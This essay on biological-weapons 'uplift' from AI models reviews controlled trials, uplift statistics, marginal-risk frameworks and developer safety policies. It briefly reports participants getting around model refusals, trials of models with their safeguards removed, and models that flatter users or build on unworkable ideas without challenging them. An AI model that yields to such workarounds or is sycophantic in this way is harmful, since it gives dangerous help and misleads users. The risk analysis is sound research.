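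Götting offers a related explanation in Transformer for why a model had beaten 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Götting suggests that people may call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold all the separate pieces in their heads without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) also reports that models can study experts' decisions and turn the patterns they find into steps for novices to follow. This is evidence about making decisions and doesn't show that a written explanation can teach manual skills.

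Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a motivated person can sometimes get through demanding technical work, but not how many similar people failed. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology task. However, a novice needs more than accurate guidance to succeed.

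Even if practical skill is the main barrier, a model might still add risk. Let *k* be the chance that an attacker gets the knowledge right, and *s* the chance that they then manage the practical work. Their overall chance of success is

*p* = *k* × *s*

If *k* is 10% and *s* is 1%, *p* is 0.1%, as in the example. A model that raises *k* to 30% triples *p*, even though the practical work is as hard as before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product with more stages, and notes that an attacker may have several routes through some of them.

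This is a problem for 1a3orn's version of the blocker test, which treats difficulty as a total from which a model can subtract only a small part. If the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, a model that triples the chance at one step triples the overall chance, however hard the other steps are. Tripling is possible as long as the chance at that step starts at a third or less.

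The sceptic can reply that knowledge and skill usually come together. People learn both in the same laboratories, so nearly everyone who could manage the practical work already has the knowledge, and giving it to people without the skill would not raise the success rate. This seems a better form of the objection than saying that laboratory work is hard. Knowledge and skill probably do come together in most professional virologists, but this is less clear for a capable scientist from a neighbouring field, who has the practical skill but lacks the particular knowledge.

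The barrier may also get weaker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in models, argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing could remove some obstacles that now protect the public. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that these developments could turn some physical obstacles into information problems. If a machine does the careful pipetting, the attacker needs to know what to order and what to ask for, and a model may be able to help with that.

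### Errors that a novice can't see

A novice also has trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each of them right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An expert might notice the mistakes and correct them, but a novice would follow the instructions and fail, quite possibly without learning why. No author or editor has checked the model's instructions, as they would have with a library book. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had people try to misuse models from around the start of 2026, the models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices. The models tended to agree too readily with the user, leave out detail and show poor strategic judgement.

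This objection gets weaker as models become more reliable. At 99% per step, the chance of a completely correct answer rises to about 82%. A novice can also ask the same question several times, compare different models or report what went wrong and ask for a correction. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) already finds that models often raise novices to expert level on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Errors are likely to remain a greater protection in a laboratory, where a failed attempt uses up materials and weeks of work, and the novice may be unable to describe what went wrong.

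### The same help for students and defenders

Students and scientists use models for the same functions that might help an attacker. A report from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, predicts important civilian benefits from AI in biology, but warns that the same tools can reduce the expertise, time and cost of making a biological weapon. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* compared models to spreadsheets, and thought that making all laboratory work 40% faster would be good for the world even if terrorists' work sped up by the same amount.

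That may be right, since there are far more scientists than terrorists. But faster research doesn't automatically cancel out faster attacks. A new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution, and a contagious virus could spread in the meantime. Another commenter suggested asking whether a model helps attackers more than it helps defenders. This is a better question than whether it helps attackers at all, because even paper and electric lighting do that.

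The scale of harm matters as well. 1a3orn notes that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and argues that even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open AI led to cures for several cancers. Critics replied that anthrax is the wrong comparison, because the main worry is a virus that spreads from person to person and could kill millions. In the essay's defense, some of the papers warning about AI had used anthrax as an example themselves.

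The argument that a model adds little because its information is already public is also in some tension with claims about the model's benefits. If a model only repeats what is in the library, it can't be very useful to students, who can already use the library. Anyone who expects it to transform education and medicine must think that selecting, explaining and troubleshooting are valuable, and then needs a reason why they would be worth so little to an attacker. One possible reason is that a student may lack only understanding, while an attacker also lacks equipment, materials and practical skill. But that is a claim about the attacker's other obstacles, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the information is public.

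The overlap between innocent and dangerous questions also limits what a ban on open-weight models could achieve. One commenter estimated that more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions can be asked innocently, so even a hosted model with safeguards would answer them. If so, attackers could still get most of the help from hosted models after a ban. The ban would still cut off answers to the remaining questions and stop attackers from escaping a host's monitoring, but supporters would need to show that this justified taking the models away from everyone else.

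### What the argument does establish

The availability argument shows that supporters of a restriction can't rely on public facts alone, although a model may still add risk. A transcript in which a chatbot correctly names a dangerous pathogen proves very little, because an encyclopedia names it too. Supporters have to show that the model gave someone help they would not otherwise have had, and that the help made serious harm more likely.

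1a3orn found that early research often failed to do this. In one much-cited exercise, students without graduate training in science used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them worrying answers. But no other group tried the same task with a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The pandemic virus paper had the same weakness. Its co-author conceded that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study didn't show the open-weight models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

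The co-author still thought that future models would increase the risk. Several other critics complained that 1a3orn had treated warnings about future models as claims about existing ones. They had a point, since the main policy paper that 1a3orn attacked said it was not claiming that existing models were too risky. A legislator can reasonably act on a forecast, especially since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. But a forecast needs evidence, and 1a3orn was right to object when companies asked the public to trust conclusions from data that no outsider could see.

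To show that a model adds help, a study would need to compare similar people doing the same task with and without the model, and the task would have to be one that holds attackers back. It would also need to measure what people can do afterwards, since a fluent explanation can leave someone feeling much more capable than they are.

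## What have experiments found about uplift over internet search?

Most researchers who have made this comparison use the same basic design. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and split them into two groups, usually at random. The control group can use the internet, while the other group can use both the internet and a model. Everyone does the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing which group each person was in. The difference between the groups' scores is the model's uplift over internet search.

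Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more capable or more persistent. It roughly balances these differences in a large trial, but two or three unusually able people can make a useless model look helpful in a small one. Most trials so far have been small, partly because they are expensive and partly because participants learn something about a dangerous subject.

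### Two trials from January 2024

One of the first comparisons was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024), published by RAND, an American research organisation. Teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. There were 15 teams of three people and four scenarios (Walsh 2024, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). All the teams had the internet, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. RAND reported that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

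The word "measurably" matters because only four teams used each chatbot. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, points out that the results depended heavily on who was in each team, a weakness RAND acknowledged. Those differences could easily have hidden a moderate effect. Walsh adds that RAND may have overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the teams only wrote plans.

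OpenAI ran a larger trial, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants typically spent about three hours on five written research tasks, each covering a different stage of a biological attack.

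Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it. For students the gap was 0.25 points. None of the differences was statistically significant, but OpenAI used a stricter threshold for significance because it made many comparisons, which raises the odds that at least one will appear significant by chance. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

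OpenAI also argued that the usual standard for statistical significance is poorly suited to safety tests, because it is designed to prevent false alarms and missing a real danger may be much worse. A cautious reader could therefore take the trial as weak evidence that GPT-4 helped experts a little.

It is unclear why the experts gained more than the students. Expertise may have helped them ask better questions, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

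OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much the internet alone provided, including step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. They concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. This supports the availability argument, at least for the models of early 2024. The version of GPT-4 in the trial couldn't browse the web or run code, and later models can do both.

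### Planning with Claude Opus 4

A 2025 planning trial by Anthropic gave a different result. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expressed the uplift as the ratio of each Claude group's score to the internet group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Before the trial, it had judged the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, but it considered 2.53 too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

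That caution seems right, because when the control group's score is low, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. Anthropic gave both the 25% and the 63% as plus or minus 13 points. If this margin is the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be as low as 50/38 (about 1.3) or as high as 76/12 (about 6.3). If it is the spread among individual participants, the averages are more certain and the range is roughly 2.0 to 3.3. Both ranges include 2.8.

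Anthropic compared the result with the RAND exercise, which had a similar design, and attributed the difference to improvements in models between late 2023 and mid-2025. This is plausible, since Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Claude model, had a ratio of only 1.53 under the same marking scheme. But RAND and Anthropic also used different tasks, participants and graders, and RAND's teams didn't have a model without safeguards.

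Every participant made at least one critical error, with or without Claude, so both groups would have failed unless they could find and fix their errors. If they could, the rise in scores from 25% to 63% would matter a great deal.

### Models and novices on virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Its questions combine text with images and list several statements, from which the test-taker must choose the true ones. In the hardest version, an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. A random guess on a question with five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of being right, so even good scores look low.

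Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on this test, and a leading model beat 94% of them. Model scores have risen since. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These scores describe models working alone, so they don't show how much a model helps a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using models for only some of them. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each.

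| Test | Novices with internet | Novices with internet and models | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No figure |

Across all the tests, models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, which is still a large effect and unlikely to be due to chance.

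The comparison with experts is less fair than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. The written results also come from only ten people, however many questions they answered.

The long-form task, in the last row, is the exception. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the key method, and the group without models did about as well as the group with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, because of the paper, participants had to read about the method rather than search for it. If so, much of what models add on such tasks may come from finding the right public source, which is useful to someone who doesn't know that the source exists. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and models refused some of the requests.

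### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Until 2026 the only trials of laboratory work were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024, in which eight people attempted some basic procedures. It saw no sign that Claude helped, and noted that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot, in which people with no background attempted a complex procedure common in biological research. It counts an improvement as real uplift only if it leaves such a person able to do the work competently, which is much stricter than requiring a higher score.

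Hong, Kleinman and colleagues then ran a trial with 153 people, which they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

Participants had to complete five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The model group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The researchers had publicly registered the trial in advance, and the staff who measured the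 results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79.

Other results were better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached each of 21 steps.

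The models were least helpful when participants had to work out which genetic sequences and materials they needed. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials no more often, because the models often gave wrong answers. During the trial, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

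### Nine successes among 153 people

Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to conclude that models made no difference. If, by chance, two more people with models had finished and two fewer without, the totals would have been six and three, and models would have appeared to double the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

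Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 8.6 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with a model. The constant 8.6 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, using a common standard of significance. With the planned rates, *n* is about 73, close to the 75 or so the researchers aimed for. But if models doubled a success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to detect the increase reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

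The problem gets much worse for rarer outcomes. In the invented example from the previous section, a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. A trial would need roughly 8,600 people in each group to detect that change, even though it triples the risk per attempt.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a person with AI help would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. Both no effect (a value of 1) and a doubling (a value of 2) are well within the range. The analysis gives a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive.

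The interval does make some claims unlikely. The upper limit for the three core tasks together is 2.35 times the internet group's success rate. In Righetti's scenario, AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus from about 1% to 11%. If mid-2025 models had produced such an effect in novices, a trial of this size would probably have detected it. A smaller effect could still matter when the harm is catastrophic, but the trial could not reliably measure one.

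### Biologists with doctorates

Someone who already has laboratory skills may get more from a model than a novice does. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists who had doctorates but no experience in weapons or biodefence to write a complete protocol for producing a particular virus. The method was difficult but published. Participants had 16 hours, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

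| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. This is the clearest sign so far that a model can improve experts' written work on a dangerous task. But no protocol was complete, and even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol would be notable.

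The table also shows how noisy such trials are. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They noticed that it sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. All ten participants had the model, so the trial shows what they could achieve with it but not how much it added.

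Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to explore what the model could do for an attacker and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists said it helped most in areas they knew least about. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

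These results predate Mythos 5, and Anthropic was less reassuring about that model. Evidence about its successor, Mythos 5.1, again relied heavily on a few people. MCNAIR notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

### Why tests, plans and laboratory work give different answers

In mid-2025 models were already beating virologists on a written test, yet novices with those models were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than novices with only internet search. Both results can be right, because the expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, decided which facts matter and described them in the correct terms. A novice in a laboratory may see only that nothing has grown, and not know which details to mention to the model. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why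 test scores overestimate how useful models are to novices.

A written plan is closer to the real task, since the participant must decide what to do and in what order. But mistakes in the plan have no practical consequences. Graders usually give credit for each part that looks right, so a model can raise the score by supplying detail. OpenAI suspected something like this in its own trial. Models tend to write long answers, whereas a person searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

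In a laboratory, the participant has to do every step well enough for the next one to work. A model can explain the steps, but it can't supply the manual skill to do them. People without a model can also learn from failed experiments and try again. This may be why so many people in the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. A model's advantage could then shrink over time, as the internet group catches up by trial and error.

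The laboratory results are therefore the most relevant to whether a novice could succeed, but a protocol trial may be more informative about an attacker who already has practical skill.

### Sceptical reviews

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, examined whether language models help attackers find information and plan, and whether specialised AI tools help them design new biological agents. They found that the research was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. In their view, the available studies suggested that existing models and tools posed no immediate risk.

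That was a fair reading of trials such as RAND's and OpenAI's. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about the models of the time is now out of date, because today's models do much better on the same kinds of task. Their criticism of the methods is less dated, because many trials still have about ten people in each group, and outsiders can't check the tasks or the marking.

Ho and Berg, in their review for the research organisation Epoch AI, noted that models mostly scored below expert level on public multiple-choice tests in early 2023. By 2025 they scored so close to full marks that most of these tests could no longer show whether a new model was more dangerous than the last. The Virology Capabilities Test was one of the exceptions. Ho and Berg also note that researchers seem to have designed one widely used set of questions mainly to help models "unlearn" hazardous information, which may be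 why it measures practical laboratory knowledge poorly.

The laboratory trial later supported their view that a high score may mean little for someone without practical skill. The models available in mid-2025 didn't turn novices into virologists, despite giving excellent answers to virology questions. The same may not be true for people with laboratory training, or for later models.

### Disputes about method

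Researchers disagree about whether participants should use models with or without safeguards. OpenAI's experts seemed to gain something when RAND's teams hadn't, and OpenAI suggested that its use of an unrestricted version of GPT-4 might help explain the difference. A trial without safeguards estimates what an attacker could get from a stolen model, or from an open-weight model of similar ability. A trial with safeguards is a better guide to what the public product adds, but its result may no longer hold once somebody finds a new way around them.

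Safeguards may also hinder people less than their designers hope. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But most of the questions came from scientific tests, so this result doesn't show that the same people could have got help with an openly stated plan to make a weapon.

How well participants use a model also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices ignored good advice or asked poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped to diagnose what had gone wrong. A trial with better-trained users might therefore find more uplift. However, Hong and colleagues had given everyone four hours of training, and people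 who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

The length of a trial can bias the result in either direction. OpenAI's participants had an afternoon, whereas a determined attacker might spend a year on a project. A short trial may underestimate a model's value because people don't have time to discover what it can do, or overestimate it because the internet group doesn't have time to catch up. Even the eight-week laboratory trial left out some of the slowest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

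Trials take time to run and publish, and by then the models tested are usually out of date. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after their last session. OpenAI had released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so most of the work relied on older models. The companies' own trials have the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product announcement, describes a model three releases newer than Mythos Preview. A null result for an old model is therefore weak evidence that a new one is safe, but a positive result stays relevant for longer, because newer models will probably help at least as much unless their developers add safeguards.

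*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices may be the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo's members and the person behind the 2001 anthrax attacks were not novices, and models may be most useful to people with some expertise and a few particular gaps. The post suggests having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it. Comparing each expert's two results would remove much of the noise from differences in ability. Researchers would have to vary the order, because people may do the second task better through practice, and it would be hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult for every specialist. The post also criticises the laboratory trial for banning forum posts and messages, which raises the question of what the control group should be able to use.

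Developers also have a conflict of interest when they run human trials of their own products. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It listed none for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was then 18 months old. It would be unfair to trust Anthropic less simply because it published a trial, since a developer that runs none has no awkward result to explain.

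Outside researchers can reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. The laboratory trial received funding from Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, and from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted the funders about parts of the design. But the funders had no authority over the design, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups. The graders also didn't know whether a sample came from someone with access to a model, which would have made it difficult for developers to get a particular result.

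## Compared with what should uplift be measured?

Uplift trials mostly use the internet as their baseline, but the same model can look very helpful or nearly useless depending on what researchers compare it with. Suppose 40% of beginners can complete a difficult task with a new model. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
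|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 38 points |
| The internet before chatbots | 15% | 25 points |
| Today's internet | 20% | 20 points |
| Another current model | 38% | 2 points |
| A hired expert | 60% | −20 points |

Comparing an attacker who uses AI with one who has no tools exaggerates the danger, because hardly any real attacker has none. The internet before chatbots is a good baseline for measuring how much difference AI as a whole has made, while another current model is better for measuring what one more release would change. A hired expert is a fair comparison only for an attacker who could find one willing to help. Today's internet is hard to interpret as a baseline because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results, so a control group that can use them may get some help from AI too.

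The choice of baseline makes a large difference in real trials. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, but 1.5 times as high as people with Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI uses several baselines in one table of its Frontier Governance Framework. It places a model in the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the model offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor help to experts. For the next tier, OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021 and gives the example of help similar to talking directly to an expert.

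The baseline matters less when a model produces new knowledge. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes chatbots that help people reproduce what experts already know from specialised tools that might help design a new virus. Existing sources don't contain a new design, so such a tool could give large uplift over every baseline except another tool with the same ability.

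### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for making these comparisons. The method is meant to assess how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper adapts the method's six steps from the way computer security specialists analyse threats, and illustrates them with two kinds of misuse.

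| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | People alter images of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already exist |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders look for flaws first and reward people who report them | Online platforms can remove known images |
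| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case in which attackers succeeded with an open-weight model | Real cases, and models that make the work much easier for non-experts |
| 5. Ask how easy it would be to defend against the new risk | Fairly easy, since defenders can use models too | Hard, since some of the models can run on a phone |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will keep misusing models that are already public |

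Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. Their conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and, as they stated, assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can now find and exploit flaws themselves, so somebody should repeat the analysis before an open-weight model can do the same.

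Existing defences can greatly reduce the effect of a large increase in attempted harm. Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 phishing emails a day and its filter stops 99% of them, so 10 get through. If an open-weight model lets the criminals send 3,000, 30 get through, so the 2,000 extra emails lead to 20 extra deliveries.

A new defence could reduce this further. If the company buys a second filter that stops half of what remains, only 15 emails get through, 5 more than before the model existed. But the company has to pay for the filter, even though the developer released the model. Kapoor and colleagues ask how easy a new defence would be, and a regulator should also count its cost and ask who pays. Otherwise, a model could appear almost harmless only because other people have spent a lot to protect themselves from it.

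Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. The pandemic virus paper that 1a3orn criticised, for example, described neither the existing risk nor any evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but can't show on its own that open-weight models increase the risk. An incomplete study also can't show that the risk is low.

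They also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. If users can easily get around its safeguards, publishing a similar model's parameters adds less risk than it would if the safeguards worked.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, repeated the method's six steps, and OpenAI later used "Marginal risk" as the heading for its policy on careless competitors.

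Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the risks against the benefits or to count what society loses if a developer keeps a model closed, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves the choice of baseline to analysts, who must decide whether to update it as new models appear.

### The problem of a moving baseline

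Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards only if a new model gives at least 1.5 times as much help as existing models, and each generation gives 1.3 times as much help as the one before.

| Generation | Help compared with the previous generation | Help compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.71 |

The fifth generation gives about 3.7 times as much help as the original model, but the rule has never imposed any requirements. If it had always used the original model as its baseline, it would have done so at the second generation.

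More generally, let *g* be the factor by which each generation increases the help, and *r* the factor that triggers the rule. If *g* is above 1 but below *r*, the rule never takes effect, even though the help grows without limit, by a factor of *g*ⁿ after *n* generations. A developer could also avoid the rule by releasing models more often. A single improvement by a factor of 1.69 would trigger it, but not if the developer split it into two releases that each give 1.3 times as much help as the model before it.

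### Keeping the baseline fixed

A fixed baseline avoids this drift. In its threshold for help to beginners, for example, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI was still applying this threshold to Astra on 1 September 2026, despite plans to rewrite the framework that contains it. Some legal texts instead avoid the drift by comparing a model's answer with "a source other than a foundation model".

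OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example of a baseline for deciding which dangers to track. It tracks a danger only if older tools could not produce the same outcome, including "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A weapon that experts could already make in 2021 can therefore count if a model would let beginners make it.

Comparing with a fixed date is difficult partly because other technology changes too. Halstead reports that the price of gene synthesis fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016, and that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI. If laboratory tools have continued to improve, beginners without a model may do better today than in 2021. Researchers who compared today's model users with results from 2021 would then wrongly attribute the effect of better tools to the model. They could avoid this by giving both groups today's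 equipment and withholding AI only from the control group.

A more serious objection is that a fixed baseline may restrict help that everyone can already get. Suppose an open-weight model gives twice as much help as the tools of 2021, and a new hosted model gives 2.1 times as much. Under a rule with a 2021 baseline and a threshold of 1.5, the hosted model would need strict filters. An attacker could download the open-weight model and get almost as much help, while the filters would interrupt students and researchers who use the hosted one.

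The danger remains. The comparison with 2021 correctly shows that AI has made attacks easier, but filters on the new hosted model would do little to reduce that danger.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A moving baseline is better for estimating what a restriction could achieve now, provided it includes only help an attacker can get. The most capable model in the world may give an attacker almost no help if it is hosted with excellent safeguards. A less capable open-weight model may be more useful because the attacker can remove its safeguards.

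The value of safeguards on the best closed models therefore depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that American models were generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that leading American companies were often only a few months apart. This estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but it is a rough guide because several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. The gap could be quite different for particular abilities, such as help with biology.

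If open-weight models follow 6 to 12 months behind, safeguards on closed models mainly delay dangerous help. Even a short delay may be valuable. In Righetti's scenario, AI raised expected deaths from engineered epidemics by about 12,000 a year. If safeguards postponed that increase by six months, they would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths, and a delay of a year would prevent about 12,000. These figures are very uncertain, and the calculation assumes that the safeguards work perfectly until an open-weight model arrives.

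A delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Six months may be enough for a software company to fix the flaws that a new model can find, as Mozilla has started to do with Firefox. Preparation would take much longer in biology, where society might need to develop vaccines or build up public health systems.

### If a competitor is less careful

If the baseline includes competitors' models, then once one company publishes a dangerous model without safeguards, the next can truthfully say that a similar model would add little risk. The first company is responsible for most of the added risk, but by then its release may be impossible to undo.

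In this case, OpenAI's policy lets it lower its own safeguards, provided they remain stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done, and it promises to share information showing that its own safeguards are still stricter. It also considers other companies' models and safeguards when deciding whether its own are good enough.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's block 40%. Under its policy, OpenAI could lower its own to 50%, still stricter than the competitor's, as long as this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Other careful companies with the same policy could do the same. They would all then be much less careful than before, though still more careful than the competitor.

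OpenAI's safeguards may become weaker if a competitor is careless. Anthropic's policy works almost in the opposite direction, because its safeguards may become stronger if its competitors are careful. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now has plans that it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It has also made some commitments to follow those recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

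Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to make promises it won't keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

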